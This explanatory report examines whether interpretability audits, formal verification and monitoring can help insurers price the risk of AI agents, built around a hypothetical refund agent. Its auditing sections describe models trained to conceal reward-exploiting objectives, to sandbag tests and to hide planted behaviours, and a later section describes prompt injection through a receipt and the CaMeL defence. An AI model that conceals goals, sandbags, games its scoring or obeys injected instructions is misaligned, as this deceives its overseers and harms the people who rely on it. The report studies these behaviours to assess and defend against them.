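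The Google DeepMind team then gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because of this experiment. It was also because other groups had reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and because most of the successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team still considered autoencoders useful for exploring data. Using them, the team found, for example, that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods found such shortcuts about as well.

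### Circuit tracing and interventions

Probes and autoencoders show what information a model's activations contain. Circuit tracing is meant to show how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, replaces parts of a language model with more readable components trained to imitate the originals. It then follows the replacement model's steps on one prompt and draws them as a graph. For the refund agent, the graph might lead from "claims to be staff" to "trusted person" to "approve".

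Anthropic's researchers roughly estimated that when they used this method in 2025, it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An insurer couldn't assume the same share for refund requests, and the severe failures might well be among the hardest to trace. Each graph also covers only one prompt and describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer differently from the original.

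An auditor can check an account like this by changing activations while the model runs. If removing the "trusted person" feature makes the agent refuse the payment, that feature affects the decision. Activation patching, described in the first section, works similarly. Another technique, steering, pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour. To make the agent more candid, the auditor could record its average activations for honest and for dishonest answers, subtract the dishonest average from the honest one, and add the difference to the agent's activations while it answers her questions.

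Interventions provide causal evidence, which probes don't. But a strong enough intervention can produce behaviour the agent would never show in use. In one set of audits, described below, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

### Finding a defect and ruling one out

If any of these tools leads the auditor to suspect the staff defect, she can claim to be a member of staff and see whether the agent opens the accounts. After that test, the tool's reliability no longer matters. But if her audit finds nothing, its value depends on how often it would have found a defect that was there. Both a guarantee and a price require this detection rate.

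To measure how well auditors can find a model's defects, researchers need models with known defects. They create these "model organisms" by training a defect into a model, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an auditing game. They trained a model with a flawed scoring system, so that it learned to exploit the system's errors, and also trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams of auditors discovered the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

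Three out of four is a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. All the teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other defects. It was also only partly a success for interpretability. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative for the task.

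Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from a model with 70 billion weights. They made 56 versions of it, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each version not to confess. An AI agent audited each version by questioning it, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

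With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI to write the openings of many different texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points for the hardest group.

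Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the auditor failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases it had seen. A sparse autoencoder found features related to input and output formats in programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Better auditors might therefore learn more from the same tools.

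An insurer also needs the rate of false alarms, which this benchmark can't provide because every model in it has a planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. One team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning that they did worse on some tests than they could have, and three that didn't. It gave some of the models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It flagged all three sound models and missed one sandbagger, so it classified only one of the five models correctly.

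The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but the distracting habits also triggered them. In a second phase, the auditors could retrain the models and did slightly better, getting two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question made both sandbaggers perform at their full ability. The same training also improved some of the sound models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

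Taylor and colleagues warn that they tested too few models to estimate a detection rate. Their first team also tried to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, so accidental defects could be easier to find.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 2% of refund agents have a hidden defect, and an audit detects 75% of these defects but raises a false alarm on 5% of sound agents. Out of 1,000 agents, 20 are defective, and the audit flags 15 of them and misses 5. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound agents and clears the other 931. So 0.53% of the cleared agents (5 of 936) and 23% of the flagged agents (15 of 64) are defective.

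To turn this into a price, suppose a defective agent has a p of 1 in 1 million and a sound one has a p of 1 in 100 million. Ordinary errors still cost $50,000 a year, and the insurer uses the same adjustment factors and profit margin as before:

| Result of audit | Chance of a defect | Expected loss per year | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | 2% | $199,000 | $349,000 |
| Clean | 0.53% | $126,000 | $222,000 |
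| Flagged | 23% | $1,260,000 | $2,212,000 |

A clean audit result cuts the premium by 36%. But the insurer still collects about $349 million in total from the 1,000 companies, because the audit only shows which agents are more likely to be defective. If developers repaired all 15 defects the audit detected, the total would drop to about $219 million.

These prices depend heavily on the detection rate. If the audit catches only 25% of defects, an agent with a clean result still has a 1.6% chance of being defective, and its premium should be about $313,000. An insurer that believed the rate was 75% would charge $91,000 too little. The insurer also needs values of p for defective and sound agents, which the audit doesn't provide.

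A guarantee would require a far better audit. The audit would have to catch about 99.5% of defects for a clean result to reduce the chance of a defect from 2% to 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, auditors would have to find all of about 600 planted defects to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

### Planted defects and natural ones

An insurer that uses a detection rate from an auditing game assumes that auditors find natural defects as often as planted ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give strong reasons to doubt this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained three harmless quirks into two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the resulting models showed a given quirk about equally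 often.

How easily auditors could find a quirk still depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. An AI investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. It succeeded only 10.8% of the time with models that had acquired the quirk during a stage of their original training, which is closer to how a natural defect might arise, and 16.3% of the time with new models that had learned it by imitating the outputs of other models. Results also varied widely with the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for translating activations into words.

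If the refund agent's audit detected 10.8% of defective agents and still raised false alarms on 5% of sound ones, a clean result would lower the chance of a defect from 2% to only 1.9%. The premium would fall by 3% instead of 36%.

The tools generally worked best when they compared the altered model with the original. For many commercial models, auditors have no defect-free original. If the refund company had adapted a foundation model, an auditor with both sets of weights could look for defects that the company had added. A defect in the foundation model would be present in both versions, so the comparison might not reveal it.

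Planting a defect can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show that the training used to plant a defect often damages the rest of the model. They examined 80 models that followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. They then planted the same rules by a gentler method and tested the models with the logit lens, which treats activations from the middle of a network as if they came from its final layer and lists the words the model would then produce. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

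The same pattern appeared in 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, food and submarines, where the logit lens revealed more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). An audit might therefore work better on a commercial model with its general knowledge intact than on a test model that has lost some. It might also work worse, because natural defects leave fainter traces. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so an insurer can't correct for the difference by reducing the measured detection rate by a fixed amount.

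### When several explanations fit

Even a tool that works as intended may not identify a single correct explanation. Suppose two of the refund agent's activations are both 2 for a receipt. Two different dictionaries of features can reproduce these values exactly. One uses two units of "no order number", which affects only the first activation, and two units of "blurred photo", which affects only the second. The other uses two units of a single feature, "suspicious receipt", which affects both activations equally.

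A sparse autoencoder favours the second description because it uses fewer features, but that doesn't show that the network works that way. If the next layer just adds the two activations, both descriptions also predict the same decision after any intervention. Circuits can have the same problem. In Hadad and colleagues' example, two different circuits always gave the same output as the full network. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether networks have one true set of concepts for an autoencoder to find.

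An insurer could misprice a policy if two explanations of a model agree on every request the auditor has tried but differ on the ones that fraudsters send later. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such a case. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one unit in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. When they repeated this with different texts, the unit responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

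### Investigating an insured loss

After a loss, the investigator knows which request went wrong and doesn't have to search for the defect. If the company has kept the request and the provider has kept the version of the model that handled it, she could recompute the activations and apply circuit tracing or patching to that case.

Trout and colleagues include this possibility in their outline of a full investigation but judge it "unlikely to be practically feasible in the near-term", partly because researchers don't agree on how reliable or mature the tools are. The tools also require extensive access to the foundation model, which raises concerns about trade secrets and security for its provider.

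The provider's cooperation would address only the second problem. In a dispute over the refund agent's $5 million loss, the insurer's expert might trace the failure to the foundation model and the company's expert to the company's instructions, and both explanations might fit the evidence equally well. A court would have no accepted standard for choosing between them.

Some causes of a failure also lie outside the network. Trout and colleagues want investigators to ask whether the company used the agent for a job it wasn't designed for or ignored warnings from earlier tests, and they consider these questions as important as the technical ones. An agent may have followed malicious instructions on a web page that has since changed. Its activations would then show that it obeyed the instructions, but not who wrote them.

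Their proposals for assessing new customers don't depend on interpretability either. They suggest that insurers ask, for example, who is responsible for an agent and what safeguards it has. One safeguard they mention is the "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making significant changes. The refund agent reads customers' messages and pays out money, so the rule would bar it from seeing private data. An insurer can check this from the agent's permissions.

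### The dispute over what interpretability can achieve

Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027 is ambitious compared with the results of these audits, but meeting it may not be enough for an insurer. If "most" meant just over half, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, a clean audit would reduce the chance of a defect from 2% to about 1%.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, think researchers should assume that the mechanistic approach will fail. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller. They also point to past methods that looked promising and then disappointed.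 In 2023, for example, researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about size applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. An insurer might only need to know whether the refund agent trusts people who claim to be staff, and the Alignment Research Center's estimates don't require an explanation that a person can read. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which often carry the risks. This is a serious objection for insurers, because a short explanation would omit the kind of severe failure that happens once in 10 million requests.

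Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can use to monitor and control a model without tracing its circuits. The probes for harmful intent are encouraging for this approach. But steering towards honesty, which also relies on such patterns, reduced the success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' audits from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind post, takes a position between these two. The post argues that even an imperfect understanding of a model would be worthwhile if it helped detect, for instance, that the model was only pretending to share its developers' aims. In an exchange with Marks about the results, Nanda said that most good applications of sparse autoencoders were in discovery and generating hypotheses. On this view, interpretability adds evidence but isn't reliable enough to use alone.

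An extra check is most useful when it catches what the others miss. Suppose a second audit of the refund agent has the same detection and false alarm rates as the first. If its mistakes are independent of the first audit's, the chance of a defect after two clean results is 0.14%. If it always gives the same answer as the first, the chance stays at 0.53%, as it was after one clean result.

Sheshadri and colleagues' audits give mixed evidence on whether tools that look inside a model help an auditor more than tools that don't. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts when it used conversation alone. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, but two tools that didn't look inside the model reached 15. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No tool that used activations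 helped to find this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model.

Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where no labelled data can separate good behaviour from bad. Suppose the refund agent learned from past decisions by staff, who sometimes mistook the best forgeries for genuine receipts. It may have learned to approve genuine receipts, or to approve any receipt that would convince the staff. Because staff label approval of a convincing forgery as correct, neither training nor tests that they grade would expose the second habit, but an explanation of the network might.

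In an earlier study, Marks and colleagues tried to show that this was possible by stopping a classifier from relying on people's gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. But simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems, though he still thinks few other techniques could solve them.

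## Does a guarantee about a model hold once the model is in use?

Even if an auditor proved that the refund agent always makes the decision the company's staff would have made, the agent could still pay the wrong person. Staff may mistake good forgeries for genuine receipts, the account lookup tool may return the wrong customer when two have the same name, or the company's refund rules may contain a loophole. If staff get 1 decision in 2,000 wrong, an agent that copies them perfectly makes 500 wrong payments a year. These cost $25,000, even though the agent's error rate against the staff's labels is zero.

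A guarantee about a network covers its outputs under stated assumptions, while an insurance policy pays for what happens afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple way to connect the two. Suppose someone proves that a system is safe under certain assumptions, and that those assumptions fail with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe for n steps with probability at least:

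(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the assumptions behind the refund agent's guarantee fail on up to 1 request in 10 million, the formula guarantees only about a 90% chance of a year without a severe failure. The chance would be the same without any proof if p were 1 in 10 million. So the insurer still has to estimate a small probability, and this one depends on fraudsters, tools and company rules as well as on the network.

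### Incomplete specifications

A specification states formally what a system must or must not do. The refund company might specify that the agent pays only when a request includes the number of a real order that it hasn't already refunded. A fraudster with a stolen order number can satisfy this rule. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm can match people's judgement in normal conditions but stop matching it once a system optimises for the stand-in. The company's rule can fail in a similar way because fraudsters look for false claims that satisfy it.

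Knowledge of the network's internals helps only indirectly here, because the company can't learn from the weights what it ought to want. An explanation might show that the agent ignores whether the refund goes back to the card that paid for the order, which would prompt the company to add a rule.

Checking some specifications would require interpretability. A company could require that its chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Taylor and colleagues attempted something similar in their audits with probes for deception, but harmless habits triggered the probes.

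### Unexpected inputs

Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that inputs will change after launch, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

Losses can also rise when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 10% of refund requests include a photograph, and the agent gets 5.5 in 1,000 of these wrong but only 0.5 in 1,000 of the others. Its overall error rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the share with photographs rises to 40%, the rate becomes 2.5 in 1,000, and the annual cost of ordinary errors goes from $50,000 to $125,000.

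An explanation could identify which features of a request cause errors, so that the insurer knows to track the share of requests with those features. A monitor could also flag requests that produce activations unlike any seen in testing. Neither would forecast how many such requests customers will send next year.

### Updates and fine-tuning

A proof or an estimate applies to one set of weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes those weights. If the refund company fine-tunes its agent every month on recent frauds, an auditor needs to know whether last month's explanation still holds.

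Some evidence is encouraging. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied how a language model with 7 billion weights keeps track of which object is in which box. They found that largely the same circuit did this in the original model and in versions fine-tuned for other purposes, such as arithmetic, and that fine-tuning had made the circuit work better.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports a less reassuring result on a set of mathematical tasks, where the circuits kept most of their components after fine-tuning but the connections between those components changed considerably. An auditor who confirmed only that the refund agent's forgery detector was still there could miss a change in how the agent used it.

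Fine-tuning may also hide a defect instead of removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning small models usually added a thin "wrapper" over their existing capabilities. A little more training on a related task restored the old capability. If the refund agent's developer trains it to stop trusting people who claim to be staff, a later update could bring that behavior back. The agent would pass tests after the repair, so looking inside the network could give an insurer useful warning.

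These experiments cover a few narrow tasks. They don't measure how often an audit's conclusion still holds after an update, which an insurer would need to know.

With Gross and colleagues' compact proofs, a developer could rerun the same verification program after each update. If the explanation used in the proof no longer fitted the model, the certified accuracy would fall. But such proofs exist only for very small networks.

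### Prompts, tools and other agents

The company can change p without changing the model's weights. For example, it might instruct the agent to be generous to long-standing customers, or connect the agent to a new payment tool. An explanation of the network could help predict the effect of the new instruction, but not whether the tool sends money to the right account.

Other companies' agents add another risk. Suppose a courier's AI agent confirms that customers have returned their goods, and the refund agent trusts the confirmation. A fraudster can then get a refund by deceiving only the courier's agent. An auditor might find from the refund agent's activations that it relies heavily on these confirmations. But to estimate how often they are false, the insurer would need information about the courier's agent, which its customer doesn't own.

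### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring as much of this as possible into the guarantee. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

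For the refund agent, the world model would cover the order database, the payment system and what customers might send. The specification might require that the probability of losing more than $1 million in a year stay below 1 in 1,000. The verifier could provide a proof that the agent meets this requirement, a proven upper limit on the probability, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation.

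Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some of the grades are:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
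| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 5: automated attacks guided by the system's internal states | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above, where it can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. The performance evaluations insurers use today would be at about level 2 or 3.

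The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, accepts that direct proofs about large transformers are unlikely to be practical. He would put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world, which would allow each action the AI proposed only if the AI supplied a valid proof with it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper could be a simple program.

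Interpretability could still contribute by turning what a network has learned into ordinary code. In a toy example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same task. Researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof was possible because addition, unlike a correct refund, has an exact definition.

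### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification can't provide strong guarantees about physical or social harm in the near term, because proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the world itself. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They ruled out failures from certain internal bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

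He expects the most serious AI threats to be even harder to model. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate several years of activity in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, the modeller wouldn't know who would read a reply or what they would do with it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

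Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dickson accepts that models can produce useful estimates, such as how likely a bridge is to fail, but objects to calling them guarantees. An insurer can set a price from an estimate. However, Dickson adds that engineers usually base such estimates on past results rather than on models alone, and insurers of AI lack past results.

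Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers the critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. A model that shows only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough. To show that a virus is harmless, scientists could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

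The refund company could use the same kind of reasoning. Suppose genuine refunds come to about $140,000 a day, and ordinary code outside the network stops the agent from paying more than $200,000 a day. That limit holds even if every customer is a fraudster and the agent approves every request, so it requires no model of how fraudsters think. But the limit is loose, since a company that took 25 days to notice the fraud could lose $5 million, and it doesn't apply if the agent can give someone else access to the accounts.

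Ammann also suggests checking systems over short periods. An advanced controller would run only while a simpler, trusted one could still return the system to a safe state. A monitor would compare events with the world model's predictions and switch to the simpler controller if they differed. The refund company could hold each payment for a day and have staff take over whenever the pattern of refunds looked wrong.

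Commenting on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it, and says that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second criticism seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on a world model that may be wrong, and monitoring is a way to find out. But he is right that the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build world models that are both true and precise enough to be useful.

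Ammann herself doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. She expects it to suit electrical grids and supply chains better. The refund agent is somewhere in between, since customers can write anything to it but it can take only a few kinds of action.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed this approach with £59 million. As of April 2025, nine teams were due to develop quantitative safety guarantees for particular uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects covers AI that manages business processes, which is close to the refund agent's work. The project uses probabilistic models of each process and an existing verification tool called PRISM.

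The wider programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that the £18 million set aside for that work had gone to verification tools instead. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's applications now focus first on cybersecurity.

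AI has made verifying ordinary software much faster. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved key security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app's encryption. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that this took four weeks, while such work usually takes experts years. People reviewed every specification, and the agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved that those versions were insecure.

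The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on some 26,000 lines that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. These lines specify the security properties and describe how the computer works. According to Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?*, the researchers also assumed that some basic cryptographic functions were secure, and didn't cover group chats. Google hasn't disclosed the cost. In Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli suggests that banks could one day prove properties of their software this way. His colleague Swarat Chaudhuri says the method is still far from working for all software.

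Dickson had doubted that advances in AI would help formal verification much before it was too late. The Signal result weakens that argument for software, but does little to resolve his doubts about modelling bodies or societies. It also concerns code that people wrote, not a neural network. For the refund agent, the benefit would be easier proofs about the code around the network, such as the code that enforces the daily payment limit.

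### Separating control from data

An agent is vulnerable to prompt injection when an attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a receipt might contain the words "send this refund to the following account". *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system that limits what such text can do without changing the language model or explaining how the model works.

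CaMeL handles a task as follows:

1. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees emails, documents or other untrusted material.
2. A second language model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an amount. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
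4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against security rules. It might refuse, for example, to send a private document to an address that came from an untrusted email.

Hidden instructions can still mislead the second model, but they can't add a step to the program or bypass the rules. This holds even if nobody understands either model, as long as the interpreter and the rules are correct. Both are ordinary software, so developers could try to verify them as Google DeepMind verified Signal's code.

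On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. If the refund agent lost the same proportion of its work, about 8%, and staff handled those 83,000 requests at $5 each, the protection would cost about $415,000 a year. Suppose half of all severe failures came from injected instructions. Preventing them would save an average of $2.5 million a year if p were 1 in 1 million, but only $250,000 if p were 1 in 10 million. The company would still need an estimate of p to decide whether the protection was worth buying.

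CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest, but the refund agent's users include the fraudsters. The company would have to treat each customer's message as untrusted and base the program only on the company's own instructions. It could add a rule that refunds go only to the card recorded in the order database, so that no message could redirect a payment.

A forged receipt would still work. The second model would read it and report a false amount, and the program would pay that amount to the fraudster's own card without breaking any rule. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can similarly make the system produce a false summary of an email. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and if the system asks people to approve too many actions, they may stop reading the requests. An insurer could reasonably charge less to cover redirected payments but should leave its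 price for forgeries unchanged.

### A policy for a changing system

Insurers usually assess a customer once a year. Mondaq argues that this doesn't work for AI systems, whose behaviour can change within weeks because of new models, new data or different users. A policy could instead name the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions, and require the company to report any change. The company would also need to be able to restore the previous version.

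Repeating all the tests after each change to the model would be expensive. In the earlier example, the 30 million tests needed to bound p at 1 in 10 million cost $300,000. If the company updated its model every month, it would spend $3.6 million a year on tests, nearly four times the $965,250 premium. Protection outside the network is cheaper to maintain, because a proof about the daily payment limit remains valid when the company replaces the model, as long as the code around the model stays the same.

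Between tests, the insurer can monitor the agent. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to check that customers keep their safeguards in place. According to Mondaq, companies without good monitoring may have to accept lower coverage limits or bear more of each loss, and policies may use a measured change in behaviour to trigger cover. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime.

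Monitoring works well for ordinary errors. The refund agent is expected to make about 19 errors a week. If the company finds the agent's errors promptly, an alarm set at 33 errors a week would go off by chance about once in seven years. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would have about a five in six chance of going off within a week.

Severe failures would be too rare for such an alarm to work, even if an update raised p from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. A monitor that read activations might do better by catching near misses, such as requests where the agent almost accepted a false claim to be staff. But after each update, someone would have to check that the monitor still measured the same thing.

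When the evidence changes, the insurer could change the price during the policy. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in p halfway through the year would add about $3.9 million to the premium for the remaining six months. Few companies would sign a contract that allowed this unless they had some way to avoid the increase. The policy could give the company a few days to restore the previous version of the model and keep the old price, and continue to cover the company in the meantime.

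Monitoring can also give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. Suppose the logs show that for three weeks before a $5 million loss, the agent had been accepting people who falsely said they were staff. The insurer could argue that the company knew about the problem, and the company could reply that nobody had read the logs. Mondaq expects disputes of this kind over ignored alerts, missing records and known faults.

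## What would lower premiums for better-understood systems encourage?

Suppose insurers charged less to cover an AI system once auditors had examined how it works inside. The refund company would have a reason to get its agent examined, or to build it on a foundation model that auditors had already examined. The model's developer would have a reason to give auditors access, and insurers would hope to attract the customers least likely to make a claim. How strong these incentives are depends on who pays for the evidence and who benefits from it.

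### Two customers and one price

Two companies could have refund agents that look the same from the outside, even though one agent has a p of 1 in 100 million and the other a p of 1 in 10 million. With the adjustment factors and profit margin used earlier, their premiums should be $175,500 and $965,250. An insurer that can't tell them apart, and has equal numbers of both kinds of customer, must charge everyone the average, $570,375.

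Suppose the safer company would pay at most $300,000 for the cover, which is less than the average price. It doesn't buy, so the insurer keeps only risky customers and has to raise its price to $965,250. The safer company then goes without a policy that the insurer could have profitably sold it for $175,500. But if fewer than about 16% of customers were risky, the average price would stay below $300,000 and the safer companies would still buy.

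George Akerlof described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as his main example. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and buyers then offer even less.

Rothschild and Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), showed that insurers can get customers to sort themselves by offering a choice of policies. Counting only severe failures, suppose the safer company has a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million, and the riskier one has a 10% chance. Before costs and profit, the insurer could charge $500,000 for full cover, or $5,000 to cover only the first $500,000 of the loss.

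The safer company chooses the small policy, because full cover costs ten times its expected loss. If the riskier company also chose the small policy, it would save $495,000 in premium and bear an extra $450,000 in expected losses, leaving it $45,000 ahead on average. But it would have a 10% chance each year of losing $4.5 million. If avoiding that risk is worth more than $45,000 to the company, it buys full cover.

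The insurer can now tell the companies apart by what they buy, but the safer one must bear 90% of any severe loss itself. If it had credible evidence of its low p, it could buy full cover for $50,000. The evidence is credible only if the riskier company would find it much harder to produce.

Carrier Management reports that the companies most willing to buy cover for generative AI are heavy users and those that have already had serious incidents, and that the Geneva Association warns of adverse selection as a result. An insurer can ask about usage and past incidents and charge for them, but differences in p that it can't observe are a harder problem.

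Once the safer companies have proved they are safe, the insurer can also infer that the rest are not, and raise their premium from $570,375 to $965,250. A risky company could then save $789,750 a year by making its agent as safe as the safer companies' agents, or by faking the evidence.

### Who would pay for the audit?

A 25% discount on the refund agent's $965,250 premium is worth about $241,000 a year. If an audit remains valid for a year, the company gains from any audit that costs less than this. If the company updates the model every month and needs a new audit each time, it gains only if the audits cost less than about $20,000 each.

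The insurer also needs a clean audit to lower expected losses by at least as much as the discount lowers premiums. In the earlier example, in which 2% of agents had a hidden defect, an audit would have to catch about 53% of the defects for a clean result to justify a 25% discount.

Auditing a whole foundation model would probably cost far more than auditing one agent. Suppose it costs $5 million. No single deployer would pay that for a $241,000 discount, but 21 could share the cost and break even. If 1,000 deployers shared it, each would pay $5,000, and together they would save about $241 million a year.

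But if the results are public, every deployer gets the discount whether or not it helped pay for them, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. If they all wait, each avoids paying $5,000 but gives up $241,000 a year.

The developer of the model could solve this by commissioning the audit and adding the cost to its prices. It would gain customers if buyers compared models partly by the cost of insuring them. But a bad result could raise the premiums of all 1,000 customers at once, so a developer with doubts about its model might prefer not to commission the audit.

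An insurer that paid for the audit would have a problem similar to the deployers'. Its competitors could use the results for free if it published them, and would have to repeat the work if it didn't. Trout and colleagues say that insurers tend to underinvest in shared data and standards because a new type of insurance usually rewards whoever has information that others lack. They argue that secrecy is worth less for AI, since the information goes out of date within months. They want insurers to support a joint research body, and note that charging for access to shared information makes it somewhat easier to fund.

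### Precedents for safety discounts

Insurers have offered large discounts for safety before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, such as those that require a second proof of identity at login and keep reliable backups. Insurers of American anaesthetists cut premiums by 15% to 25% for those who adopted recommended safety practices.

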